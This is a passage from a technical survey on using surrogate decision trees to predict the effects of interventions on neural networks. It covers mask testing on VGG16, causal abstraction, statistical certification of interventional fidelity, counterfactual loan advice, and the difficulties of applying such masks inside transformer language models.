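| lion | tiger cat | lion | failure | no |
| speedboat | container ship | container ship | side effect | yes |
| goldfish | goldfish | goldfish | unchanged, as intended | yes |

The success rate is 2 out of 3, the side-effect rate is 1 out of 2, and interventional fidelity is 3 out of 5. An engineer who wants to stop the network from answering "lion" cares about the first two numbers, while someone who wants to predict the effects of untried masks needs the third.

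For All to class k, the success rate and interventional fidelity are the same number. The mask makes the tree answer k in every case, so the network agrees with the tree exactly when it also answers k:

P[g(m(z)) = T(m(z))] = P[g(m(z)) = k]

If the tree assigns a share t of the cases to another class because of ties, the two numbers differ by at most t. The confusion matrices of Hada and colleagues therefore imply that interventional fidelity is close to 100% for this goal.

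An average over many masks can hide one that never produces agreement. If 15 of 16 masks produce agreement on every image and the other produces none, interventional fidelity is still 93.75%. An analyst who plans to use one mask should measure agreement for that mask alone.

### Testing masks directly

Anyone with access to the network can measure all three quantities by running it. The features F(x) do not depend on the mask, so the analyst can compute and store them once, then run only the head for each mask. Running VGG16's head takes about 50 million multiplications per image. Testing all 38 masks on all 3,200 test images takes about 6 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds.

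Masks are easy enough to test directly that there is little reason to infer their effects from the tree's observational fidelity. The tree is more useful for choosing which masks to test. There are 2⁸¹⁹² ways to switch off some of VGG16's features, far too many to try, and the tree reduced the choice to 38. Even if half of those masks failed, testing would still identify the ones that worked.

An analyst who tests many masks and keeps the best will probably overestimate how well they perform, because some will have done well partly by luck. Testing the chosen masks again on new images gives a fair estimate.

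Interventional fidelity still matters when nobody can test each mask before using it, such as when software generates a new mask for every image and applies it immediately. The operator then relies on the tree's predictions and needs to know how often they are right across the masks the software might generate.

### Testing one node of the tree

A working mask shows only that the network ends up in the right class. To find out whether the network makes anything like the tree's individual decisions, researchers can use causal abstraction, the framework behind the swaps that Sutter and colleagues studied. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it with two maps. The state map τ translates the network's activations into values of the simple model's variables. The intervention map ω translates a change to the network into a change to the simple model. The simple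 model H describes the network N exactly if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(state of N after i) = state of H after ω(i)

In other words, the researcher gets the same answer by intervening on the network and translating the result as by translating the intervention and running the simple model. For a tree, τ can turn the features into a left or right decision at each node.

Each of those swaps is an interchange intervention, in which the network runs on a base input but one internal part takes the value it had on a source input. The four-feature tree from earlier shows how this works for a node. Its root tests z₁ + z₂ − z₃ ≥ 0 and sends cases left to class C. Its second node tests 2z₄ − z₁ ≥ 0 and sends cases right to B and left to A.

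Suppose we want the root to decide as it does for the source while the second node decides as it does for the base:

| | Features | Root's sum | Second node's sum | Tree's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0, 3, 1) | −2 | 1 | C |
| Source | (3, 0, 2, 4) | 1 | 5 | B |
| Base with features 1–3 copied from the source | (3, 0, 2, 1) | 1 | −1 | A |
| Base with only the root's sum changed | (1, 1.5, 1.5, 1) | 1 | 1 | B |

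The root should now send the case right, and the second node should still send it right, so the tree's prediction for the swap is B. Copying all the root's features does not carry out this swap, because feature 1 also affects the second node. The last row instead raises feature 2 and lowers feature 3, which only the root uses. The researcher then runs the head on (1, 1.5, 1.5, 1) and checks whether it outputs B.

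Geiger and colleagues call this kind of change a distributed interchange intervention. It converts the activations to new coordinates, swaps some of those, and converts back. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a rotation to change coordinates. A rotation would not separate these two nodes, because it keeps the new axes at right angles and the nodes' weight vectors are not at right angles to each other. Geiger and colleagues' definition allows any invertible change of coordinates, which is enough to separate them.

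Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps with matching outputs. With N inputs and one node, there are N² ordered pairs of base and source. For VGG16's 3,200 test images, that is about 10 million, so a researcher would normally test a random sample. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the score equals ordinary agreement on outputs.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of how a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs can differ from its agreement with a simple model under swaps. The toy network gives the correct answer for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The simple model has two internal variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, for a total of 32 swaps. The network and the simple model agree on 26 of them, or 81.25%. Training the network on the outcomes of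 swaps raised this to 100% without changing its answers to the four inputs.

Researchers still use this score to measure faithfulness, as in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025). A high score for a tree's nodes would be much better evidence about the order of its decisions than a working mask would be. But it would not show that the masks work, because the swaps use values the network produced from real inputs, while a mask inserts zeros and constants.

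The score also depends on how the researcher changes a node's sum. VGG16's tree has 19 decision nodes, so their sums leave most of the 8,192-dimensional feature space undetermined. Many different changes to the features give a node the same new sum, and the head may respond differently to each. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that incompatible explanations can get equal scores on this measure too, and that researchers usually report the score without a margin of error.

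### How many tests are enough

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee shows how to add margins of error to all these scores. The researcher states a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions, Π, and gives every test a score Y between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score over both distributions:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from the inputs and I from Π

For interventional fidelity, Y is 1 if the masked tree and network agree and 0 if they do not. If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance and draws each test independently, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

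|measured average − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

To estimate fidelity to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, the researcher needs

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.02²) = 3.689 / 0.0008 ≈ 4,612 tests

A margin of 1 point takes four times as many samples as a margin of 2 points. The number needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible masks.

By the same formula, the success rate of an All to class k mask, measured on VGG16's 3,200 test images, has a margin of error of 2.4 points. None to class k uses only the 200 or so images of one class, so its margin is 9.6 points. Hoeffding's inequality gives much wider margins than necessary when almost every test has the same result. For yes-or-no scores, Asiaee notes that researchers can use exact binomial intervals instead. If a mask works on all 200 images, its true success rate is at least 98.5% with 95% confidence, because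 a mask with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of working on all 200.

#### Looking at results early

Hoeffding's margin is valid for a single look at the results. A researcher who checks after every 100 tests and stops as soon as the score looks good has many chances to be misled by a lucky run. A confidence sequence solves this problem with a series of intervals, one for each possible number of tests. The probability that all of them contain θ is at least 1 − δ, so the researcher can stop at any point.

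A simple way to build one is to divide the permitted error among all the possible looks, with

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

for the look after n tests. These amounts add up to δ. The price is a wider interval. After 4,612 tests, the margin is 4.8 points instead of 2, and a 2-point margin takes about 31,000 tests.

Asiaee recommends a more efficient method based on betting. For each possible disagreement rate r, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that r is wrong. If r is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The researcher can therefore reject any r whose gambler reaches $20.

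Suppose r is 10% and every test shows agreement. With the largest bet Asiaee allows, each test multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, so 62 tests are enough to reject this rate. In practice, the bets start at zero and grow. Asiaee's program needed 64 tests to certify at least 90% fidelity for a model identical to the original, compared with 889 for the simple confidence sequence.

#### How the choice of interventions affects the score

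Asiaee tried the method on a small network that reads MNIST digits and has 512 units in its second hidden layer. The surrogates were simplified copies of the network that kept 256 of those units. In each test, every remaining unit had a probability p of taking its value from a second image, and Asiaee made the corresponding swap in the original network.

| How the copy was simplified | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
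|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging units with fitted linear formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Removing random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

The best copy agrees with the original on 99% or 69% of tests, depending only on how many units the tests swap. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the researcher states Π. For a tree, Π should consist of the masks someone intends to use, at their intended strength. A high score for masks that switch off 20 features would be weak evidence about masks that switch off 200.

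The method of scoring disagreement can also matter. With mild swaps (p up to 0.2), Asiaee found no detectable difference between three scoring methods. At p = 0.5, one surrogate had a fidelity of 67.4% when Asiaee compared only the predicted classes, but 57.8% when Asiaee compared the full set of class probabilities.

Testing two surrogates separately can leave their scores too close to tell apart. Running both on the same inputs and interventions and averaging the differences is more efficient, because cases that are hard for both cancel out. At p = 0.5, the merged copy beat the copy with random units removed by 3.3 points in this kind of comparison. The betting method gave a margin of 1.6 points, so the difference was probably real, but the simple confidence sequence's margin of 6.7 points was too wide to establish one. Hada and colleagues could compare their oblique tree with the linear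 classifier this way by applying the same masks to both surrogates and the network.

The method also works for interventions that do not involve a surrogate. Asiaee tested sets of attention heads, the parts of an attention layer, in the language model GPT-2 Small. The task was to identify which of two people in a sentence received something. Asiaee disrupted the sentence, then restored the chosen heads' normal activations and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned.

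Three heads restored 96.4% of the behaviour, and 13 heads restored 97.2%. After 2,000 tests, the margin of error was about 0.5 points with the betting method and 7 points with the simple method. An engineer could conclude that both sets restore most of the behaviour, but the evidence that the larger set is better is weak.

#### Searching for failures

Once a few masks have failed, it is natural to test more like them. A plain average would then underestimate fidelity, because the tests over-represent the masks that fail. Asiaee corrects this by drawing from a mixture of Π and a distribution that concentrates on suspected failures, then weighting each result by

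w = probability under Π / probability under the mixture

Suppose that None to class k masks make up 10% of Π, and the researcher draws from Π half the time and picks one of these masks the other half. These masks then make up 55% of the tests. Each result from one of them gets a weight of 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18, and every other result gets a weight of 0.9/0.45 = 2. The weighted average estimates the same fidelity as drawing only from Π would.

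The targeted search did not save many tests in the experiments. A version that learned from past failures took a median of 118 tests to show that a poor surrogate's fidelity was below 70%, compared with 88 for random sampling, although it was faster in three of five matched runs. It took 3,800 tests to certify that a better surrogate's fidelity was at least 90%, while random sampling took 1,217. Random sampling is the better default for a headline score, and a targeted search is worth adding when the researcher wants to examine individual failures.

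### Tests that separate rival models

A fidelity of 99% allows the tree to be wrong about one intervention in a hundred. Khanzadeh and colleagues aim for a guarantee about every permitted intervention up to a stated size. Because ordinary data cannot decide between models that all fit it, they use interventions to narrow down the list. Their procedure, interventional separation selection, works like this:

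1. List all the candidate models that fit the ordinary data.
2. Find the smallest permitted intervention on which two remaining candidates predict different results.
3. Carry it out on the real network and discard every candidate that predicted wrongly.
4. Repeat until no permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates.

If a correct model was on the list, the procedure never discards it. The candidates that remain at the end agree with each other on every permitted intervention, so they also agree with the correct model and therefore with the network, even on interventions nobody has run.

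Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on networks that read three coloured digits. One set of tests allowed recolouring by up to 0.5 in total, on a scale where green is 0 and red is 1. Each image had about 212 such interventions, and the procedure needed an average of 13.6 of them to predict the network's output probability to within 0.05 on all the others. Every certificate was right across 1,728 runs in which a correct model was on the list.

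The guarantee fails if the list contains no correct model. In three of the networks, an internal unit had no effect on the output, although every candidate model predicted that it would. With larger changes allowed and interventions on that unit included, 97% of the certificates were wrong. The procedure did not detect these errors because it only tries interventions for which the candidates' predictions differ, and all the candidates were wrong about that unit in the same way.

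The example with two identical features shows how this happens. Suppose the candidates are the redundant head, which needs at least one of the two features, and the single-feature head, which needs z₁, but the real head reads only z₂.

| Features (z₁, z₂) | Redundant candidate | Single-feature candidate | Real head |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | positive | negative | positive |
| (1, 0) | positive | positive | **negative** |

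The candidates disagree only on (0, 1). The real head outputs "positive" there, so the procedure keeps the redundant-head candidate and stops without testing (1, 0), where that candidate is wrong.

Random checks can catch such errors. Khanzadeh and colleagues ran up to 20 random interventions after each certificate, which exposed 69% of the wrong certificates. If a model is wrong about a share ρ of the interventions, a researcher needs about ln(1/β)/ρ random checks to find an error with probability 1 − β. When ρ and β are both 5%, that is 60 checks, while 20 checks would find an error only 64% of the time.

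The useful part of this work for surrogate trees is how it chooses tests. An analyst could fit several trees with different sparsity penalties or starting weights, look for masks on which they disagree, and test those masks on the network first. The guarantee probably would not hold, because a small tree almost never equals a network's head exactly, so a list of such trees would not contain a correct model. The analyst would still need random tests to estimate how often the best tree is wrong.

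### A test protocol for a mask

Suppose an analyst has designed a mask to stop VGG16 from classifying images as lions. Before the mask is applied, the network labels 200 of the 3,200 test images as lions and the other 3,000 as something else. A reasonable test would go as follows.

1. Before running anything, write down the exact mask, the images it should work on, the intended result and the requirements. Here, the requirements might be a success rate of at least 95% and a side-effect rate of at most 1%. If the claim covers a family of masks, state the distribution Π as well.

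2. Set aside images that played no part in training the network, fitting the tree or choosing the mask and its constants.

3. Run the masked features through the tree. If ties or shared features make the mask fail there, redesign it before testing the network.

4. Run the head on the masked features of every image in the test set. Record the network's original class, its new class and the masked tree's class, so that the same run gives all three measures.

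5. Report the counts with a margin of error. With exact binomial intervals at 95% confidence, up to 4 failures among the 200 lions are compatible with a claim of at least 95% success. Up to 20 changes among the other 3,000 images are compatible with a claim of at most 1% side effects. Also report side effects by class, since 20 changed tiger cats could matter more than 20 changes spread over 15 classes.

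6. If there are several masks, make each interval stricter. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of masks. With 38 masks and 3,200 images, Hoeffding's margin for each All to class k mask grows from 2.4 to 3.4 points.

7. Run control masks of the same size, to find out whether the tree's choice of features made a difference.

8. If anyone will use the tree to predict masks that nobody has tested, draw at least 60 random masks from the range they might use and compare the tree's prediction with the network's answer for each. If the two disagree, estimate interventional fidelity over that range with a larger sample before relying on the tree.

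9. Repeat the test after any retraining or fine-tuning, because the features may have changed and the same mask may no longer work.

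## Changing a network's inputs on a tree's advice

A tree fitted to a network's raw inputs can suggest changes that ordinary people might make. Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application, and a surrogate tree approves anyone whose income is above a threshold. The applicant wants to know whether a higher income would also change the network's decision. Changing the income, unlike masking internal features, doesn't interfere with the network's computation. But the smallest increase that changes the tree's decision puts the applicant just above the threshold, where the tree and the network are most likely to disagree.

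### Reading a counterfactual from a tree

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, introduce LORE, a method that explains one decision of any classifier by fitting a small tree around that case. Their example is a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The tree rejects the clerk's loan because the age is at most 25, the job is "clerk" and the income is at most 900. LORE finds a counterfactual in four steps:

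1. List every path that ends in the other class. This tree has four paths to "grant".
2. Count the conditions on each path that the applicant fails.
3. Keep the paths with the lowest count.
4. Change only the features that fail, and only as far as the nearest value that passes.

Two of the four paths need a single change, either raising income above 900 or changing the job category to "other". The income path changes the input to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 900 + ε, where ε is very small.

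Other methods minimise the distance between the old case and the new one, but the new case still ends up at the boundary. If it were well inside the approved region, a slightly smaller change would also get the applicant approved, so the proposed change would not be the smallest.

Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026), in *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, prove a version of this for planning problems, such as choosing which districts get a health-care facility. Because the planning problem determines the possible boundaries, they can then build a tree whose splits lie on the boundaries where the best counterfactuals can occur. An analyst who fits a small tree to a neural network usually has to estimate the boundary from examples.

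### A threshold that is slightly wrong

Suppose applicants' incomes, in thousands, are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The tree approves incomes above 50, and the network approves incomes above 53. Their decisions differ only between 50 and 53, so the tree's observational fidelity is 97%. An analyst who reads the tree advises every rejected applicant to raise their income to 51. The network rejects an income of 51, so the advice fails for everyone who follows it.

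If the network's threshold were 47 instead, fidelity would still be 97%, but the advice would work for everyone. It would require a larger change than necessary, and applicants between 47 and 50 would receive it even though the network already approves them. The success rate can therefore be 0% or 100% at the same fidelity.

The earlier bound on disagreement, W times the ordinary rate, shows why 97% agreement helps little. If the rejected applicants moved to random incomes between 50 and 100, each of those incomes would be twice as likely as in the original data. W would be 2, so disagreement could not exceed 2 × 3% = 6%. It would equal 6%, because 3 of those 50 units lie below the network's threshold. But the advice sends everyone to a single income, so no finite W exists and the bound does not limit disagreement.

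Advising applicants to reach 54 would solve the problem in this example, because both models have a single threshold and 97% fidelity guarantees that the network's is between 47 and 53. An analyst cannot rely on this with a real network, which might disagree with the tree anywhere. It might, for instance, reject incomes between 60 and 63.

Measuring fidelity separately at each leaf helps only a little. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the original model gives a case there the same class as the tree does. In the example, fidelity is 94% at the tree's "approve" leaf, but the network still rejects everyone at 51. REASONX, a tool for querying trees, also lets users add linear constraints, so a user could ask for the smallest change that clears the threshold by at least 5. State and colleagues acknowledge that they must assume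 high fidelity when the tree is a surrogate.

### How often LORE's counterfactuals worked

Guidotti and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals from the tree also held in the original model. They trained support vector machines, random forests and neural networks on three datasets covering income, credit and the risk of reoffending. They then explained the models' decisions on a held-out fifth of each dataset.

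For each decision, LORE uses a genetic algorithm to generate about 1,000 similar cases, then fits a tree to the model's predictions for them. The algorithm starts with copies of the original case, repeatedly mixes and alters them, and keeps the variants that stay close to it. It searches for equal numbers of cases with the original decision and with the opposite one, so many of them lie near the model's decision boundary. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) points out that different samples lead a local surrogate to different approximations of that boundary.

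Guidotti and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with four simpler sources of training cases. The first two columns of results are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missed positives and false positives.

| Source of the tree's training cases | Fidelity on those cases | Fidelity on cases that fit the counterfactual rules | Counterfactual cases that held |
|---|---|---|---|
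| Genetic algorithm (LORE) | 0.993 | 0.756 | 58.8% |
| Nearest and random cases, with classes rebalanced | 0.965 | 0.733 | 49.1% |
| Nearest and random cases | 0.904 | 0.712 | 49.4% |
| A selection of the nearest and random cases | 0.869 | 0.708 | 50.1% |
| The 100 nearest cases | 0.855 | 0.583 | 34.9% |

LORE did best on all three measures, but about four in ten of its counterfactual cases failed in the original model, despite a fidelity of 0.993. That fidelity score is inflated because it was measured on the cases used to fit the tree. The results are averages over all the models and datasets, so the results for neural networks alone may be better or worse.

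The pattern fits the threshold example. The counterfactual rules cover a whole region on the other side of the tree's boundary, while the counterfactual case lies right beside that boundary, where agreement was lower. Higher fidelity didn't reliably help. Fidelity ranged from 0.869 to 0.965 across the three methods that used random cases, but about 50% of the counterfactuals held with each method.

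### Making the advice more reliable

#### Sampling more inputs

An analyst can place the tree's boundary more accurately by fitting the tree to more cases. Like TREPAN, Bastani and colleagues' method generates extra cases at each node. It draws them from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the training data. In the income example, with 1,000 evenly spread cases, the tree's boundary would usually fall within about 0.2 of the network's threshold.

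Their trees had higher fidelity than ordinary CART trees on all 12 tasks they compared. These are the F1 scores for the three tasks in which the original model was a neural network classifier:

| Task | CART | Active sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.949 | 0.956 |
| Dermatology | 0.964 | 0.997 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.820 | 0.842 |

These scores come from ordinary test cases, not cases changed on the tree's advice. Bastani and colleagues prove that, with more sampling, their tree converges to the one their algorithm would build with unlimited data. That tree can still differ from the network, for example where the network's boundary is slanted.

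The advice can also vary from run to run. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes model, on average 52% of corresponding nodes in two trees had the same test. Taking ten times as many samples raised this to 67%.

They also checked some of the tree's answers about interventions. The original model here was a random forest that predicts diabetes risk. One question was whether quitting smoking would lower the predicted risk for a group of patients. To find the forest's answer, they calculated

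E[f(x) | C, do(C′)] − E[f(x) | C]

where f is the forest's prediction, C describes the group and do(C′) sets the smoking entry to "no". A negative result means that the change lowers the average prediction. The tree gave the right answer to all four questions they checked, some about interventions and some about ordinary predictions, while a competing list of rules got three right. This is encouraging, but four questions are very few. The direction of an average effect is also easier to predict than whether one person's decision will flip.

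#### Copying the network's answers into the tree

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) makes some of the tree's counterfactuals exact. It divides a photograph into segments and describes each altered version by a list with 1 for each visible segment and 0 for each one blacked out. A tree fitted to these lists predicts the network's probabilities for several classes. For each leaf, the method finds the version that reaches it with the fewest segments blacked out, runs that version through the network, and replaces the leaf's prediction with the network's output.

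The network classified one photograph of a dog with a tennis ball as "tennis ball", with a probability of 99.6%. Sokol and Flach used the tree to find what would change this to "golden retriever" if the segment with most of the ball stayed visible. The solution was to hide two other segments, which gave "golden retriever" a probability of 91%.

Each leaf now matches one version of the photograph exactly but fits the others less well. On 100 photographs, replacing the predictions roughly doubled the average error for the top class, from 0.0069 to 0.0144. The tree with the more reliable counterfactuals therefore has the higher average error. A tree with a leaf for every version has no error, but it is effectively a lookup table of the network's outputs, and ten segments already require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

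The answers also depend on how the analyst hides a segment. In a photograph of a husky, Sokol and Flach hid everything except one segment. The network gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77% when they filled each hidden segment with its average colour, but 9% when they filled it with black.

The guarantee does not extend to continuous quantities such as income, because a leaf like "income above 50" covers infinitely many values and no single value represents them all. But the analyst can still check a recommended income by running it through the network. In the threshold example, one run at 51 would show that the advice fails.

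#### Checking before giving advice

*MASCOTS* (2025), a method for time series such as heart recordings, makes this check during its search. It uses an interpretable surrogate to guide its edits, but it tests the original model's prediction after each change and keeps editing while that prediction stays the same. A poor surrogate may make the search slower or the edits larger, but a change in the surrogate's output alone doesn't end the search.

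*Explanations Go Linear* (2025) instead reads counterfactual rules from a surrogate tree and returns real training cases as examples. Real cases avoid impossible combinations of features, but the method selects cases that the tree puts in the other class, and the network may classify those near the boundary differently. In the income example, a real applicant with an income of 51 would be misleading, because the network rejected that person too.

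A bank can easily run such a check by entering the changed application. Applicants usually can't, so they depend on the bank having done it.

### Counterfactuals as a measure of fidelity

Researchers also use counterfactuals to judge how well a surrogate imitates a model. The simplest measure is validity. DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes it in an online catalogue of evaluation methods as the share of counterfactuals that change the model's prediction. A counterfactual generated from a surrogate is valid if it changes the original model's prediction.

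The catalogue also describes a comparison that DFKI credits to Amparore and colleagues (2021). The researcher generates one counterfactual from the surrogate and another from the original model, then measures how similar they are. The comparison is meant to show whether the models' boundaries are close together, because models can give the same outputs for different reasons.

A tree's counterfactual can be similar to the network's without being valid. For an applicant with an income of 40, the tree's counterfactual is just above 50 and the network's is just above 53. The two are 3 units apart, but the tree's counterfactual fails because it is below the network's threshold. If that threshold were 47, they would still be 3 units apart, but the tree's counterfactual would work.

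Validity is also misleading on its own, because advising everyone to reach an income of 99 would score 100%. A useful report would therefore give both validity and the size of the recommended change.

*REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) criticises an earlier measure, LEAF's "prescriptivity", for treating overshooting the boundary as being as bad as undershooting it. The criticism is fair if the purpose is to give advice, because an applicant who overshoots still gets the loan, unlike one who undershoots. REVEL instead compares the models' full sets of class probabilities at the recommended point.

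Some new work on surrogates does not test whether a recommended change works in the original model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, for example, measures only R², the consistency of explanations across repeated samples, and their similarity for neighbouring cases. Researchers have many measures for evaluating explanations but no agreed standard. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) sorted the measures from 362 publications into 41 groups.

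### The network's output and the real outcome

Even advice that changes a model's output may not change the outcome the model predicts. One branch of Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree covers patients over 50 with high cholesterol. It classifies them as low risk if they have had any of several other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and as high risk otherwise. The forest and the patient data show the same pattern, so the tree describes the model correctly here.

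A physician told the researchers that these diagnoses have no known connection to diabetes risk. Patients with these diagnoses have probably seen a doctor recently, who may have recommended ways to prevent diabetes. Adding a nail infection to a patient's record could therefore lower the predicted risk, even though having a nail infection does not prevent diabetes.

The smoking calculation has the same limitation, because f is the forest's prediction, not the patient's health. The calculation also changes only the smoking entry, while a person who quits may change in other ways that affect both the prediction and the real risk. State and colleagues call such altered cases "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual" to avoid confusion with causal claims.

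Some counterfactuals describe changes that nobody can make. In one of LORE's examples, from data on criminal defendants, the model would no longer classify a person as high risk if their recorded race were Native American. This is useless as advice, but it could help an auditor who suspects discrimination, provided the auditor confirms it on the original model.

### Using a language model's stated reasons

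A language model's input is text, which has no ready-made list of features such as age and income. *LAMP* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2026) uses the reasons the model gives for an answer as features. Its surrogates are linear models instead of trees, but they raise the same question of whether a surrogate can predict the effect of changing an input.

The method first prompts the language model to classify a text, report a probability, and list the factors behind its answer with a weight for each. It combines these factors into about five. It then changes the weights slightly at random and prompts the model with the new weights and the same text to get a new probability. After repeating this many times, it fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from the weights.

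Chen and colleagues tried this with four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which newer versions have since replaced. The average R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.42, so on average the formulas explained less than half of the variation in the reported probabilities. The researchers attribute this partly to texts where the model is nearly certain, because its probability barely changes in those cases.

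Until this point, the researchers had changed only the weights in the prompt. To test the surrogates on changed text, they had a language model rewrite each passage to reflect different weights. For example, "thoroughly uninteresting" in a film review became "somewhat engaging". The original model then read the new passage and reported a new probability and new weights. The researchers entered those weights into the formula and squared the difference between its prediction and the reported probability. A prediction of 0.7 for a reported probability of 0.9 would score 0.04.

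LAMP's surrogates had lower errors than simple baselines, such as always predicting 0.5. They also outperformed most surrogates built with two established methods, LIME and SHAP, although SHAP did slightly better in two of the film-review comparisons. This is good evidence that the formulas carry over from changed weights to changed text, at least for small edits.

However, the formula used weights that the model gave after reading the new passage. Someone planning an edit would not have those weights yet, and getting them from the model would also reveal the new probability. The test therefore shows that the model's weights and probabilities are consistent with each other, but not that an analyst could predict an edit's effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that the stated factors can act as "bona-fide control dials". A stronger test of that claim would predict the new probability from the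 planned weights before the model reads the edited text, and count how often a predicted change of class occurs.

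## Trees and interventions inside transformers

Hada and colleagues write that their approach also applies to language, but they tested their masks only on image classifiers. Modern language models are transformers, and the masks rely on several properties of VGG16 and LeNet5 that transformers lack.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. These lists make up the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds its results to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each token separately through a row of neurons. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score for every token that could come next.

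### Where to cut a transformer

In VGG16, the features at the cut are never negative, small groups of them matter for each class, and the features are the head's only input. No cut through an ordinary transformer has all three properties.

An analyst could cut the model at the residual stream. Later layers compute everything from the stream, so the rest of the model is a proper head. But values in the stream can be negative, so a feature that the mask keeps may push a case the wrong way. Replacing the kept features with fixed positive numbers would work in the tree, but it would erase differences between inputs that None to class k is supposed to preserve.

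The individual numbers in the stream also have no special role. Rotating the stream and adjusting the weights that read and write it would give essentially the same outputs, so nothing in training ties a class to a few of these numbers. This is a bad sign for a sparse tree, since rotating VGG16's features raised the sparse tree's error to 11.3%. The stream also contains many numbers, and the total varies with the length of the prompt. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 per token, or 76,800 for a 100-token prompt.

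The other option is to cut at the neurons of one MLP. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or a plural verb. Negative values can also be handled in some models. GPT-2's neurons use the GELU function, a smooth relative of the ReLU that never falls below about −0.17, so adding 0.17 to every kept neuron's value restores the guarantee in the tree. In many newer models, though, each neuron's value is a product of two numbers and can be strongly negative.

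However, the neurons don't carry everything. Their results join a stream that already contains the work of earlier layers, and later layers read both. If r is what the stream already contains, the rest of the model computes

y = g(z, r)

instead of g(z). A tree that takes only z can still agree with the model on nearly all ordinary inputs, because z and r usually favour the same answer. A mask changes z but not r, so the model may keep giving the answer that r favours.

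### Text instead of a list of classes

A surrogate tree predicts one of a few classes, while GPT-2 predicts one of about 50,000 tokens. Researchers often avoid this mismatch by studying a question with only a few possible answers, such as "is" or "are". A tree can approximate the model's choice between those answers, but it doesn't predict how the mask affects the model's other text. For a broader goal, such as stopping a model from giving medical advice, no single token could serve as class k, so someone would first have to label whole answers.

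One mask may also not suit every prompt. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) tried a fixed intervention on language models, multiplying the 100 most active neurons in a layer by 1.5 and the next 400 by 1.2. Amplifying neurons relevant to a subject improved the models' answers, but the best intervention varied across layers and subjects. The paper therefore trains a small network to choose the multipliers for each query.

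An image classifier runs once per image. A language model runs once for every token it writes and reads its own earlier output each time, so the researcher has to decide when to apply the mask. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) sets the chosen neurons to zero at every token except the first, while *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) intervenes only when the model generates its first token.

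Small errors add up over a long answer. If a surrogate predicts each token of the masked model's output correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it predicts a whole 100-token answer correctly only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 99.9% per token, this rises to about 90%. Some of these errors would be harmless changes of wording, but others would change the rest of the answer.

Generation also makes it harder to tell why an intervention worked. Once the masked model writes a different word, its next input is different, so the unmasked features F(x) change as well. The model may then reach a new decision because of the new text, not because of the mask's direct effect. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a good control. The researchers repeat the intervention but force the model to reproduce its original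 text up to its answer, so only the internal activations differ.

### Many layers after the cut

VGG16's head has two hidden layers, but a cut in the middle of a large language model leaves dozens of layers after it. Any of these may contain another pathway sufficient to produce the same output.

Even removing something in a late layer doesn't rule this out. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied the ninth layer of a 12-layer GPT-2 model on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something. It found internal features that each responded to a particular name. When a feature's name was the correct answer, removing that feature reduced the name's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67, compared with a typical lead of 3.71. Removing it had almost no effect on other sentences. With 15 such features removed at once, the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly.

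This is evidence that the features contribute to the answer without being necessary for it. But removing 15 features is a weaker test than it sounds, because each feature mostly concerns one name, so the researchers may have removed only one or two that were relevant to any given sentence.

### What sparse features restore

The features in that experiment came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

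z = Σ s_j d_j + e

Each d_j is a learned direction, s_j is how strongly that direction is present in z, and e is the part of z that the autoencoder does not reproduce. In common designs, the s_j are never negative and most of them are zero. A tree fitted to the s_j would therefore have inputs much like VGG16's features.

After changing the s_j, the analyst must decide whether to keep the error term e when converting them back into activations. Dropping e changes the model's behaviour even if the mask does nothing, but keeping it preserves any information it contains about the class, including information the mask was meant to remove.

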